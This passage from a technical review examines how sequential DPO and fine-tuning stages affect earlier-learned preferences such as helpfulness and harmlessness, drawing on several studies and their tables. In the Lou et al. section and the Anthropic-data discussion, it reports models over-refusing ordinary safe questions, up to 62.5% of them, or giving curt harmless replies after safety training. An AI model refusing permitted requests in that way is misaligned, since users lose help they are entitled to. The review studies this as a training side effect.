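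A helpfulness stage that moves θ by a vector *d* changes the margin of a harmlessness pair by β *d*·(φ<sub>w</sub> − φ<sub>l</sub>). This change is zero only if *d* is perpendicular to the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The harmlessness preference can therefore grow or shrink even if the two stages use entirely different prompts.

The first prediction is more robust. In this model, each DPO update depends only on the training data and on how far θ has moved from the reference. Sequential DPO resets the reference at each stage, so with the same data and settings, the helpfulness stage moves θ by the same *d* whether it comes first or second. Margins therefore add exactly, even though the stages share weights and even if both stop early. In a real network, the features φ change during training, so margins can add only approximately. A large departure from additivity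 would suggest that the first stage had changed how the network responds to the second.

Limited data is another problem. Most preference pairs have a single label, so the observed preference for the chosen response is 100%. For such a pair, the DPO loss has no finite optimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. How far the preference moves then depends less on any true reward than on when the developer stops training and how the other pairs change the same weights.

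Errors in the estimated reward also have a large effect, because they are inside the exponential. If training overestimates the reward of a response by 0.1, the response's weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. Assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, Wachi and colleagues proved limits on how much such errors can reduce helpfulness and safety. These limits also grow exponentially with the error divided by β, and errors from the two stages add up. The limits describe worst cases, so actual losses may be much smaller.

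The errors are likely to be largest for responses unlike any in the data. A helpfulness stage that makes detailed answers more likely in general can also make a robbery plan more likely, even if that plan isn't in any pair. Reward margins may not show this, as in the earlier example of the second plan.

Developers also stop training before it reaches the optimum. A first stage that ends early leaves a weaker preference for the second stage to act on. If the second stage ends early, the second reward gets less than its full weight, so a study could report good retention of the earlier preference largely because the model learned little of the second objective.

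### A gap that more training does not close

Shared weights can also cause a loss that longer training doesn't repair. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate target answers by raising their log-probability. Many developers use this sequence to adapt a finished chat model to a new task.

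The theorem concerns a weighted average of the two losses, with weight λ on DPO and 1 − λ on SFT. The gap is the difference between the sequentially trained model's average loss and the lowest average loss achievable with any model parameters. The theorem assumes the exp(θ·φ) model, bounded features, and the same number of training steps in each stage. Under these conditions, there are datasets for which the expected gap stays above a positive constant for any λ between 0 and 1, however many steps the training takes.

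The proof builds such a dataset from two prompts with two possible responses each, and a model with a single adjustable number θ. On the DPO prompt, the chosen response has probability σ(−θ/2), so DPO pushes θ down. On the SFT prompt, the target answer has probability σ(θ/2), so SFT pushes θ up. The two prompts are different and no label contradicts another, but the model has only one number with which to serve both. With β = 1 and the reference at θ = −10, the losses simplify to

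$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{5 + \theta/2}\right) \qquad\qquad f_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

| θ | Chosen response (DPO prompt) | Target answer (SFT prompt) | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (joint optimum) | 92% | 8% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 10.00 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

Training starts at θ = 0. The DPO stage pushes θ below −10 in steps that shrink as θ falls. The SFT stage then pushes θ back up, and its steps follow the same formula with the direction reversed, so they shrink as θ rises. Because SFT starts further from the region where its steps become small than DPO did, each SFT step is at least as large as the corresponding DPO step. SFT therefore moves θ up at least as far as DPO moved it down, and θ ends at zero or above, where the average loss is at least 0.27 above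 the joint optimum.

More steps don't help, because the SFT loss keeps falling as θ grows and nothing in the second stage limits that growth. The published proof works through only equal weights, λ = 0.5. It also contains two small errors that don't affect the conclusion. It gives the reference as −5, but its formulas use −10, and it gives the gap as about 0.257, but the same formulas give 0.271.

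The theorem is consistent with the ideal case because it drops two of that case's assumptions. First, the SFT stage has no reward or KL penalty, so it doesn't reweight the previous model by exp(*r*/β) and has no finite optimum at which to stop. Second, the single number θ links two prompts that an ideal model would treat separately, and that model could give both the chosen response and the target answer a probability close to 100%.

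Joint training can't do that with one number either. At the joint optimum, the target answer has a probability of only 8%, so the example contains a real trade-off, caused by the model's lack of capacity. The theorem shows that training in sequence balances the two objectives worse than necessary because it favours whichever came last. Fernando and colleagues also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero if training switches randomly between the objectives, as their ALRIGHT algorithm does.

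They argue that a KL penalty would not prevent the forgetting, since the two stages use different data. This is plausible, because the penalty covers only the current stage's prompts, but it isn't part of the proof. The theorem shows that the forgetting occurs with a constructed dataset, but not that it occurs with common ones.

The researchers looked for similar conflicts between the two datasets they used in their experiments, which were a version of the Anthropic preference data and a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. They matched each prompt with the closest one in the other set. Even these matches were only moderately similar, mostly in sentence structure rather than meaning. Some matched prompts had very different answers, which might indicate a conflict, but the researchers describe this evidence as less conclusive than their constructed example.

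## What happens when two objectives are trained one after the other with DPO?

The earlier preference can weaken, hold steady or grow stronger, depending on the two objectives and their data. The most direct evidence comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in a row, using four datasets and both orders. When the average margin of the earlier preference fell, the later stage usually reduced it no more than it did in a model without the earlier training, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for much of the loss.

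### Eight runs

In each run, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on one objective, then continued training it on the other. After each stage, they scored held-out preference pairs for both objectives against the original model. Lou and colleagues had already run sequential DPO as a baseline, but they reported only how often their method beat it, which doesn't show how much the model lost on the first objective.

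Anthropic's dataset has separate halves for helpfulness and harmlessness, while PKU-SafeRLHF labels each pair of responses for both qualities. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced a set of responses rated on several attributes, of which Bhandari and colleagues used verbosity and coherence. UltraFeedback contains responses written by language models and scored for qualities including instruction-following and honesty.

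The table shows what happened to the objective that came first in each run.

| Dataset | Earlier → later objective | Margin before later stage | Margin after | Accuracy before later stage | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
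| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following → honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction-following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

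Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points in five runs and rose by less than 3 points in the other three. The test sets had 1,000 pairs each for the two safety datasets, about 700 for UltraFeedback, 527 for verbosity and 422 for coherence. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the five falls, but the three rises may be chance. The researchers used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

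### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the Anthropic data

The first objective partially degraded in both Anthropic runs. Helpfulness lost 69% of its margin and two thirds of its accuracy gain during the harmlessness stage. In the other order, harmlessness lost 24% of its margin and a third of its accuracy gain.

The objective trained last also ended up weak. Helpfulness training on its own brought helpfulness accuracy to 66.1%. After a harmlessness stage, the same training brought it to only 57.8%, because the harmlessness stage had lowered it to 38.1%. When helpfulness was trained first, it finished at 55.4%, so the order made a difference of only 2.4 points. Harmlessness behaved similarly, finishing at 61.4% when trained first and 59.7% when trained last.

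Both objectives finished well below the level they reached alone, and their final levels hardly depended on which was trained last. Starting with harmlessness gave slightly higher final scores on both, but the gaps are small enough to be chance. If the main problem were that later training overwrites earlier training, the later objective should have finished close to the level it reached alone.

The way Anthropic collected the data may explain why the harmlessness stage did more damage. Crowdworkers picked out the more harmful response, so a model can learn from the data what to avoid but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted their models to explain why a request is harmful, or even to talk the user out of it. But a reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough to score well. A model that learns to reply this way may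 also become less forthcoming with ordinary requests.

### Verbosity and coherence

For each attribute in HelpSteer2, Bhandari and colleagues paired two responses to the same prompt if the responses' ratings differed by at least one point on a 0-to-4 scale. Training on verbosity therefore teaches a model to favour the more detailed of two answers, and training on coherence teaches it to favour the better organised one.

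Coherence is a weaker signal than verbosity. According to *HelpSteer2*, most of the responses are coherent because strong models wrote them, and coherence ratings average 3.64 out of 4. Verbosity ratings average 2.00 and are more spread out. Verbosity had a margin of 4.048 after its training stage, compared with 0.925 for coherence after its own.

The losses in margin were small, at 7% for verbosity and 22% for coherence. The loss in coherence was more serious when measured by accuracy, which fell from 66.0% to 57.0%, erasing more than half of its gain. With 422 test pairs, 57% is only just distinguishable from no preference.

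Whether the preference for verbosity weakened depends on the measure. Its reward margin and accuracy both fell, but the length-normalised margin rose for 60.9% of verbosity pairs. The two margins can easily disagree when one response is much longer than the other. For example, the chosen response might have 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. If coherence training lowers the average log-probability per token by 0.01 in the chosen response and 0.02 in the rejected one, their total log-probabilities fall by 3 and 2. With β at 0.3, the reward margin then drops by 0.3, about as much as in the experiment, while the length-normalised margin rises by 0.01. Since the more verbose response is usually the longer one, at least part of the apparent loss could come from length alone.

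### A safety preference that grew stronger

Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF produced a margin of 14.071, about 15 times the margin for the Anthropic data, with the same number of training pairs and the same settings. Many of the PKU pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe response, which makes the preference easy to learn. The helpfulness training that followed did not weaken this preference. Accuracy stayed at about 96% and the margin grew by a fifth.

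Bhandari and colleagues attribute this stability to the strength of the harmlessness signal, but a simpler reason may be that the helpfulness data also teaches harmlessness. When they trained the original model, which had no strong safety preference, on PKU's helpfulness pairs alone, its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 50% to 73.5%, because the chosen responses in those pairs are mostly benign. The sequential run therefore shows that a strong safety preference survives later training that also favours safety, but not that its strength would protect it from training that works against it.

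In the other order, with harmlessness trained second, accuracy on helpfulness fell from 67.3% to 57.4% while its average margin doubled. The researchers conclude from the drop in accuracy that helpfulness degraded. A run from the original model again helps explain the result. Training it only on harmlessness raised the average helpfulness margin by 0.761 but moved only 51.4% of helpfulness pairs in the right direction, so it must have raised some pairs' margins a lot while lowering nearly half of them.

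Changes like these can outweigh a weak preference. Suppose two thirds of the helpfulness pairs have a margin of 1.3 and the rest have −0.7, for an average of about 0.63. Harmlessness training then adds 5 to a random half of the pairs and subtracts 3.5 from the others. The average rises to about 1.38, but accuracy falls from 67% to 50%, because the second stage now determines the sign of every margin. If something like this happened in the experiment, harmlessness training changed the model enough to outweigh the small helpfulness gains, even though the harmlessness data did not consistently favour less helpful responses.

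Harmlessness training lowered the average helpfulness margin on the Anthropic data but raised it on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the names of two objectives cannot reliably show whether they conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova found something similar in reward models. Harmlessness training improved results on their adversarial helpfulness pairs, and the helpfulness-trained models did better on harmlessness tests where the right behaviour was to answer the question.

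### Two objectives that are almost the same

Positive transfer was clearest on UltraFeedback. The instruction-following margin rose from 8.195 to 15.114 during later honesty training, and the honesty margin more than doubled when the order was reversed.

The two objectives were barely distinct. Honesty training alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.1% from instruction-following training. Instruction-following training alone produced an honesty margin of 7.471, compared with 5.331 from honesty training. Since each objective improved at least as much from training on the other as from training on its own data, the second stage was close to a repeat of the first.

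This makes UltraFeedback a useful control, but weak evidence about how different objectives help each other. It shows that starting a new stage and resetting the reference model don't by themselves harm an earlier preference, so the losses in the other datasets must have come from what the model learned in the later stage or how much that stage changed it.

### Which preference pairs changed

The table shows the average change in length-normalised margin for the earlier objective's pairs, which Bhandari and colleagues grouped by how strong the preference was after the first stage. Positive numbers are losses.

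| Dataset | Earlier objective | Lowest margins | Second group | Third group | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| Anthropic | Helpfulness | 0.000 | +0.044 | +0.030 | +0.093 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | +0.011 | −0.005 | −0.016 | −0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | −0.035 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | −0.032 | −0.055 | −0.084 | −0.151 |
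| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | −0.017 | 0.000 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | −0.106 | −0.104 | −0.240 | −0.805 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | −0.019 | −0.048 | −0.234 | −1.027 |

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on the Anthropic data, the pairs with the strongest preferences lost most. They lost 0.093 on average, which means that the typical token probability in the chosen response fell by about 9% relative to the rejected one. The weakest pairs didn't change on average. In UltraFeedback, the strongest pairs gained most, and for honesty the ratio of chosen to rejected token probability nearly tripled.

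Strong preferences are therefore not especially fragile in general. Even within the Anthropic data, the pattern depended on the training order, because harmlessness lost a little in the two weaker groups and almost nothing in the stronger ones.

Some of the contrast between groups may be due to chance, because the pairs were sorted by margins from a single run. Chance would produce small gains at the bottom and small losses at the top, as seen for coherence, and it may explain part of the helpfulness result. It can't explain the gains at the top in UltraFeedback or in PKU's harmlessness pairs. Response length might partly explain those gains, since a given change in total log-probability shifts the per-token average more in a short response.

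The averages also combine many pairs that improved with many that got worse. In the harmlessness run on the Anthropic data, the average change was a loss of only 0.013, and 47.5% of the pairs improved. When harmlessness training came second, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs still improved, despite the large overall loss. Even in UltraFeedback, where the average gain was large, about a fifth of the pairs got worse.

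### The effects of the two stages roughly add up

Theory predicts that a stage shifts margins by about the same amount whether or not another stage came before it. Bhandari and colleagues don't test this, but their figures allow a test. The next table compares how training on each objective affects the other when it starts from the original model and when it follows a stage on the other objective. The second column of numbers gives differences between reported margins.

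| Dataset | Objective in training | Margin measured | Change from the original model | Change after the other stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Anthropic | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | −0.363 | −0.273* |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
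| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | +7.471 | +7.783 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | +6.152 | +6.919 |

\* The paper's figure; its rounded margins give −0.272.

The two effects in each of the eight rows have the same sign, and their sizes are often close. Harmlessness training lowered the Anthropic helpfulness margin by 0.508 in a model without a previous helpfulness stage and by 0.503 in a model that had just completed one. The match is poorest for the effect of verbosity training on coherence, where the agreement in sign means little because −0.005 is practically zero. The sizes also differ on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin about twice as much when it followed a harmlessness stage.

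The same reasoning predicts the final margin for each objective. For Anthropic helpfulness, adding the gain from its own training to the loss from harmlessness training gives 0.731 − 0.508 = 0.223. The actual margins were 0.228 when helpfulness was trained first and 0.283 when it was trained last. Across the four datasets, 13 of the 16 final margins are within 15% of the predicted value, and all 16 are within 27%. This test is easier to pass than the comparison in the table when an objective has a large effect on its own margin, because a small side effect from training the other objective hardly changes the total.

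The same regularity seems to hold in individual pairs. Harmlessness training moved 38.1% of Anthropic helpfulness pairs in the right direction when it started from the original model, and 39.3% when it followed helpfulness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the corresponding figures are 51.4% and 51.3% for harmlessness training, and 73.5% and 71.8% for helpfulness training. The comparison is rough because the first figure in each case uses total log-probabilities and the second uses averages per token. The HelpSteer2 figures don't match, perhaps because its verbosity pairs differ so much in length.

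As expected, the changes in accuracy from successive stages are not additive. Instruction-following training raised accuracy on honesty by 34.3 points from the original model but by only 1.7 points after an honesty stage, when most pairs were already positive. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy on helpfulness by 1.4 points from the original model but lowered it by 9.9 points after a helpfulness stage. The swamping effect would produce this reversal, since a model at 50% has no net gain in accuracy to lose.

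### Is it forgetting?

The margin of the earlier objective fell in four of the eight runs. In three of those four, the later stage lowered the margin no more than it did in a model that had never gone through the earlier stage. These three losses look like side effects of the later objective. There is no sign that the earlier preference was fragile because it was recently learned, or that the model lost it simply because training had moved on.

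The exception is coherence. Verbosity training barely changed it in the original model but weakened it in a model that had already been trained for coherence. This result is the best candidate for forgetting in a stricter sense, though it comes from the smallest test set and some of the shortest training.

This reading is complicated by the fact that Meta had already aligned the original model. When harmlessness training makes the model less helpful than before, it may be losing part of what Meta's alignment training taught it. Both figures in a row of the table could then reflect forgetting, one of Meta's training and the other of the added stage. Repeating the runs from a model with no preference training would help separate the two.

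Whatever this effect is called, the model's earlier preference ends up weaker. Because the effects are nearly additive, a developer could train on a new objective alone, measure the change in the older objective's margin, and use it to roughly forecast the change in the full sequence. A forecast of accuracy would be much less reliable, as the PKU helpfulness result shows.

### What the comparison between datasets can't settle

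Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their signals are, and which is trained first. Consistent with this, their measurements of gradients and adapter weights show little direct opposition between the two stages. But they use only one dataset for each kind of relationship, and the datasets also differ in the amount of training.

In HelpSteer2, a stage took about 58 steps for coherence and 69 for verbosity, compared with about 281 for each objective in the Anthropic and PKU safety datasets and 875 in UltraFeedback. All stages used the same learning rate, but the batch size was 8 pairs for UltraFeedback and 32 for the others. The modest margin losses in HelpSteer2 may therefore reflect short training, and the large gains in UltraFeedback may partly reflect long training. The contrast between the Anthropic and PKU results is more reliable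 because both used the same number of steps and the same settings.

All eight runs used one 8-billion-parameter model, LoRA adapters and the same random seed. The agreement between the two orders is somewhat reassuring, since each dataset provides two separate checks on additivity, but it doesn't replace repeated runs. The study also didn't train on both objectives jointly, and it scored fixed responses rather than text the models generated.

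### A check with written answers

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a way of creating training data and compare it with ordinary sequential DPO, run in both orders. They started from a Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and took harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the models' answers to harmful requests, and a language model judged the helpfulness of their answers to ordinary requests.

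| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| Both at once | 56.2% | 71.1% |

As in the Anthropic data, training on either objective made the model worse on the other, whether it came first or second. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness win rate by a similar amount in both orders, 14.1 points when applied to the starting model and 14.9 points when applied after helpfulness training.

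Harmlessness, by contrast, fell much further when the model had first been trained for it. Helpfulness training lowered harmlessness by 8.3 points in the starting model but by 33.9 points in the harmlessness-trained model, which lost more than three quarters of what it had gained. Percentages needn't add up as margins do, but a gap this large suggests that the new safety behaviour was much easier to lose than whatever safety the starting model already had.

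The low final harmlessness score may reflect how the two datasets compete, or how the developer balances them, more than forgetting caused by training in sequence. The model trained on both objectives at once gave harmless answers only 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the same as the model that learned harmlessness first, and the two were nearly equal in helpfulness. The joint result comes from another experiment in the same paper, and a different mix of the data could give a different result.

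The order mattered much more for Huang and colleagues than for Bhandari and colleagues, whose final accuracies differed by at most 3.8 points between orders. Putting harmlessness last made Huang and colleagues' model 18.5 points more harmless and 9.9 points less helpful. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) instead of one, and at twice the learning rate. Either difference could have made the last stage more dominant, as could the switch from fixed pairs to written answers.

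Their results also limit what the stable PKU run can show. They took their harmlessness data from the same family of datasets, and after training on it the model gave 90.4% harmless answers. The later helpfulness stage still removed most of the gain, so a strong safety signal was not enough to protect the preference. That stage used general-purpose UltraFeedback data, whereas the PKU helpfulness pairs had raised harmlessness even in the original Llama model.

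## What makes the loss larger or smaller?

Losses tend to be large when the later data rewards the opposite of what the earlier stage taught, and when the later stage includes supervised fine-tuning or uses a high learning rate. They tend to be small when the later data is mostly unrelated to the earlier objective, although one artificial test produced a near-total loss even then. Few studies changed only one of these factors at a time, so the factors are hard to rank.

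### Contradictory data

Lou and colleagues made helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by altering the PKU-SafeRLHF data to include refusals, which are completely harmless but don't help the user. They then ran sequential DPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted strongly. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels agreed with only 37.1% of the harmlessness labels on held-out pairs, and one trained on the harmlessness labels agreed with 35.4% of the helpfulness labels. Agreement would be about 50% if the two sets of labels were unrelated.

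After the harmlessness stage, the 7B model refused many ordinary requests. After each epoch, the researchers asked it 200 safe questions and counted the refusals, first by keyword search and then by reading the answers.

| Epochs of harmlessness training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe questions refused | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |

A second model went through the same stages, but its harmlessness stage also gave some weight to the helpfulness reward. It never refused any of the questions, so a model can learn from this data without refusing everything.

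The loss didn't grow steadily with more training. Refusals halved in the second epoch and then slowly rose again. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the drop, but this was a single training run and another might look different.

Harmlessness training might have made any model refuse more, whether or not it had first learned to be helpful. Lou and colleagues also trained a model only on harmlessness, so this can be checked indirectly. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the protected model's on two sets of helpfulness prompts. At 7B, the protected model beat the harmlessness-only model on 64.6% and 68.6% of prompts, and the sequential model on 81.5% and 78.0%. The sequential model therefore seems less helpful than one with no helpfulness stage, and the 13B results show the same pattern. If the effects of the two stages simply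 added up, as they roughly did for Bhandari and colleagues, the helpfulness stage should have left some benefit. Lou and colleagues don't discuss this result, and they didn't compare the two models directly.

### Model size

The sequential model won about 59% of harmlessness comparisons against the protected model at 7B, but only 43% to 46% at 13B, even though harmlessness was the last thing it learned. According to Lou and colleagues, the 13B sequential model had started to answer everything with extremely simple, harmless replies.

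They put this down to the larger model's greater capacity. Refusals are easy to learn because nearly the same words fit any prompt, and a larger model can learn them in fewer steps. Nothing in the second stage's loss rewards the model for staying helpful, so the extra capacity only speeds up the overfitting. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at combining helpfulness and harmlessness, but those models were trained on both kinds of data at once, so they could use the capacity to learn when each was called for.

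The drop in harmlessness is partly due to the scoring. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4's score averaged its ratings for safety, understanding of the user's intent and quality of language, so a curt refusal can be safe and still lose points on the other two. The evidence on model size comes from only two models, and the test with 200 safe questions covered only the smaller one.

### A loss without contradictory data

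The loss can be severe even when the labels from different stages don't contradict each other. In another experiment, Lou and colleagues added four made-up tokens to responses from the PKU data and trained a model in four stages, one for each token. In the first stage, every chosen response contained the first token, while each of the other three had a 10% chance of appearing in any response, chosen or rejected. In the second stage, every chosen response contained the second token, and the first now had the 10% chance. The last two stages followed the same pattern, so no stage gave the model a reason to drop a token it had already learned.

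| Share of final responses with | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Protected method | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

After sequential DPO, the model included only the last of the four tokens in its responses. The protected model included all four in half of its responses, so the loss was not a trade-off between incompatible objectives. This is a much clearer case of forgetting than any in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments.

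The later data doesn't pull the model towards any particular rate of background tokens, because DPO learns from differences between the two responses in a pair, and background tokens make no consistent difference. The first token ended at 10.7%, close to the 10% background rate, but if the model had copied the later data, the second and third tokens should also have ended near 10%.

The tokens may instead have competed for the same position. If they all go at the end of a response, for example, making the fourth token more likely there must make the others less likely. Real qualities rarely compete so directly, since one sentence can be both polite and accurate. The token trained first was also retained best, so the loss didn't simply grow with the number of later stages. Lou and colleagues report only the final rates, so it's unclear when each token disappeared.

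Real attributes held up far better over four stages. The same researchers trained a model on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. The protected model beat the sequential one in 57.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity. If sequential DPO had wiped out the first three attributes, the protected model should have won by much more. A correct, coherent answer is usually a helpful one too, so the second and third stages probably reinforced the first. The number of stages therefore seems to matter less than what the later ones teach, though neither experiment varied only the number of stages.

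### Conflicting results on ordinary safety data

Lou and colleagues also trained a 7B model on the original PKU data, without the added refusals, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. The protected model won 76.9% and 76.2% of comparisons on two sets of harmlessness prompts, but only 53.1% and 56.3% on helpfulness prompts. This suggests that helpfulness training without protection made the model much less harmless. Yet when Bhandari and colleagues trained on similar data in the same order, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96%.

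The two results may not conflict, because they use different baselines. Bhandari and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier state, while Lou and colleagues compared a sequentially trained model with one trained differently. The second stage of that other model's training still rewarded harmlessness, so it could have done better even if the sequentially trained model had lost nothing. A win rate also measures how often one answer is better, not by how much, and only one of the judge's three ratings was for safety.

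There are also reasons to expect a larger loss in the Llama 2 experiment than in that of Bhandari and colleagues. It used about six times as much training per stage, with two epochs on about 27,000 pairs. Its β was 0.1 rather than 0.3, which allows a model to move further from its reference. Its starting model had only learned to follow general instructions, while Bhandari and colleagues started from an aligned one.

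Log-probabilities on fixed pairs may miss changes in the answers a model writes. Huang and colleagues found a large loss of harmlessness in written answers after a helpfulness stage, though with helpfulness data from another source. Some loss in the Llama 2 model seems likely, but the 76% figure can't show how large it was. *SPO* (2024), the first version of the same paper, describes tracking helpfulness and harmlessness scores during the second stage, but only for the altered data. The same scores for the original data would show how large the loss was.

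### Six tasks in a row

Li and colleagues tested a longer and more varied sequence on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The six datasets are a set of general instructions, a set of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, another safety dataset, and finally TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

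When nothing protected earlier tasks, average backward transfer (BWT) was −13.36 across three measures and −9.21 according to the model judge. The judge's average final score was 39.7 for sequential training, compared with 54.8 for models that each learned a single task and 57.0 for one that learned all six at once. Joint training worked as well as separate training, so the tasks are compatible and the shortfall comes from learning them in sequence. With two objectives, however, Huang and colleagues found that joint training did no better than one of the sequences.

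Only about half of that shortfall is forgetting. BWT averages over the five earlier tasks, so a value of −9.21 means an average fall of 9.21 × 5/6 ≈ 7.7 points over all six. The average task therefore scored about 39.7 + 7.7 = 47.4 just after its own stage, which is 7.4 points below the score of a model trained on that task alone. Training in sequence also made the model worse at learning new tasks.

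The loss can't all be attributed to DPO, because every task began with three epochs of supervised fine-tuning at 20 times the learning rate of the DPO that followed. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce exact wording, without a reference model to limit how far it changes. TruthfulQA's answers are mostly a single sentence, so the last stage may have made the model terse in general. That would fit the steeper fall in BLEU-4, which compares wording and had a BWT of −19.06. No run used DPO alone, so the contribution of each kind of training is unknown.

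The order of the tasks and the choice of starting model also seem to matter. Li and colleagues varied these only for methods with some protection against forgetting, including replay, which mixes in data from earlier tasks. With replay, the judge's BWT was −6.66 in the default order and −3.41 in reverse. When replay started from other models in the default order, it was −3.51 for a Mistral model and −2.62 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

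### Supervised training after safety training

Ung and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then a capability task, or in the reverse order, without using preference data. Each dataset had 2,261 examples, each stage lasted 100 steps, and they averaged the results over three random seeds.

The safety tasks were BBQ, which tests for social bias; ToxiGen, where the model classifies statements about social groups as toxic or not; and SaFeRDialogues, where it responds to feedback that one of its messages was unsafe. The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CQA and CQA2). The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on whichever task came first.

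| Pair of tasks | Loss in safety task when it came first | Loss in capability task when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ and ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ and CQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ and CQA2 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGen and ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGen and CQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGen and CQA2 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues and ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
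| SaFeRDialogues and CQA2 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairs, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. But scores on the capability tasks often started closer to chance, so they had less room to fall. The model reached only 61% on CQA2, where guessing gives 50%, so a drop of 7.37 points after BBQ training removed two thirds of its margin over guessing. On BBQ, which has three options per question, guessing gives about 33% and the model started at 98%, so its loss of 13.52 points in the same pairing was about a fifth of that margin.

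Answer format may matter more than whether a task concerns safety. Performance on ToxiGen, a two-way choice, fell by far the most after training on CQA2, which is also a two-way choice. Performance on BBQ fell most after ARC and CQA, which have four and five answer options. Performance on SaFeRDialogues, which requires free-text answers, fell little after any of these tasks. The later task may be overwriting a way of answering rather than knowledge about bias or toxicity. Consistent with this, a third training stage with just 5% of the safety data, or about 113 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy.

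These safety tasks mostly test whether a model can recognise toxicity or avoid a biased inference, not whether it refuses dangerous requests. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well a model would still refuse such requests after the same training.

### Curvature and learning rate

Ung and colleagues also looked for a general reason why some tasks suffer more. Suppose training on task A ends at weights θ<sub>A</sub>, where its loss *L*<sub>A</sub> is at a minimum, and training on task B then moves the weights by Δθ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the increase in task A's loss depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards:

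$$L_A(\theta_A + \Delta\theta) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The same movement does more harm where the curvature is greater, and doubling the movement quadruples the upper limit on the harm.

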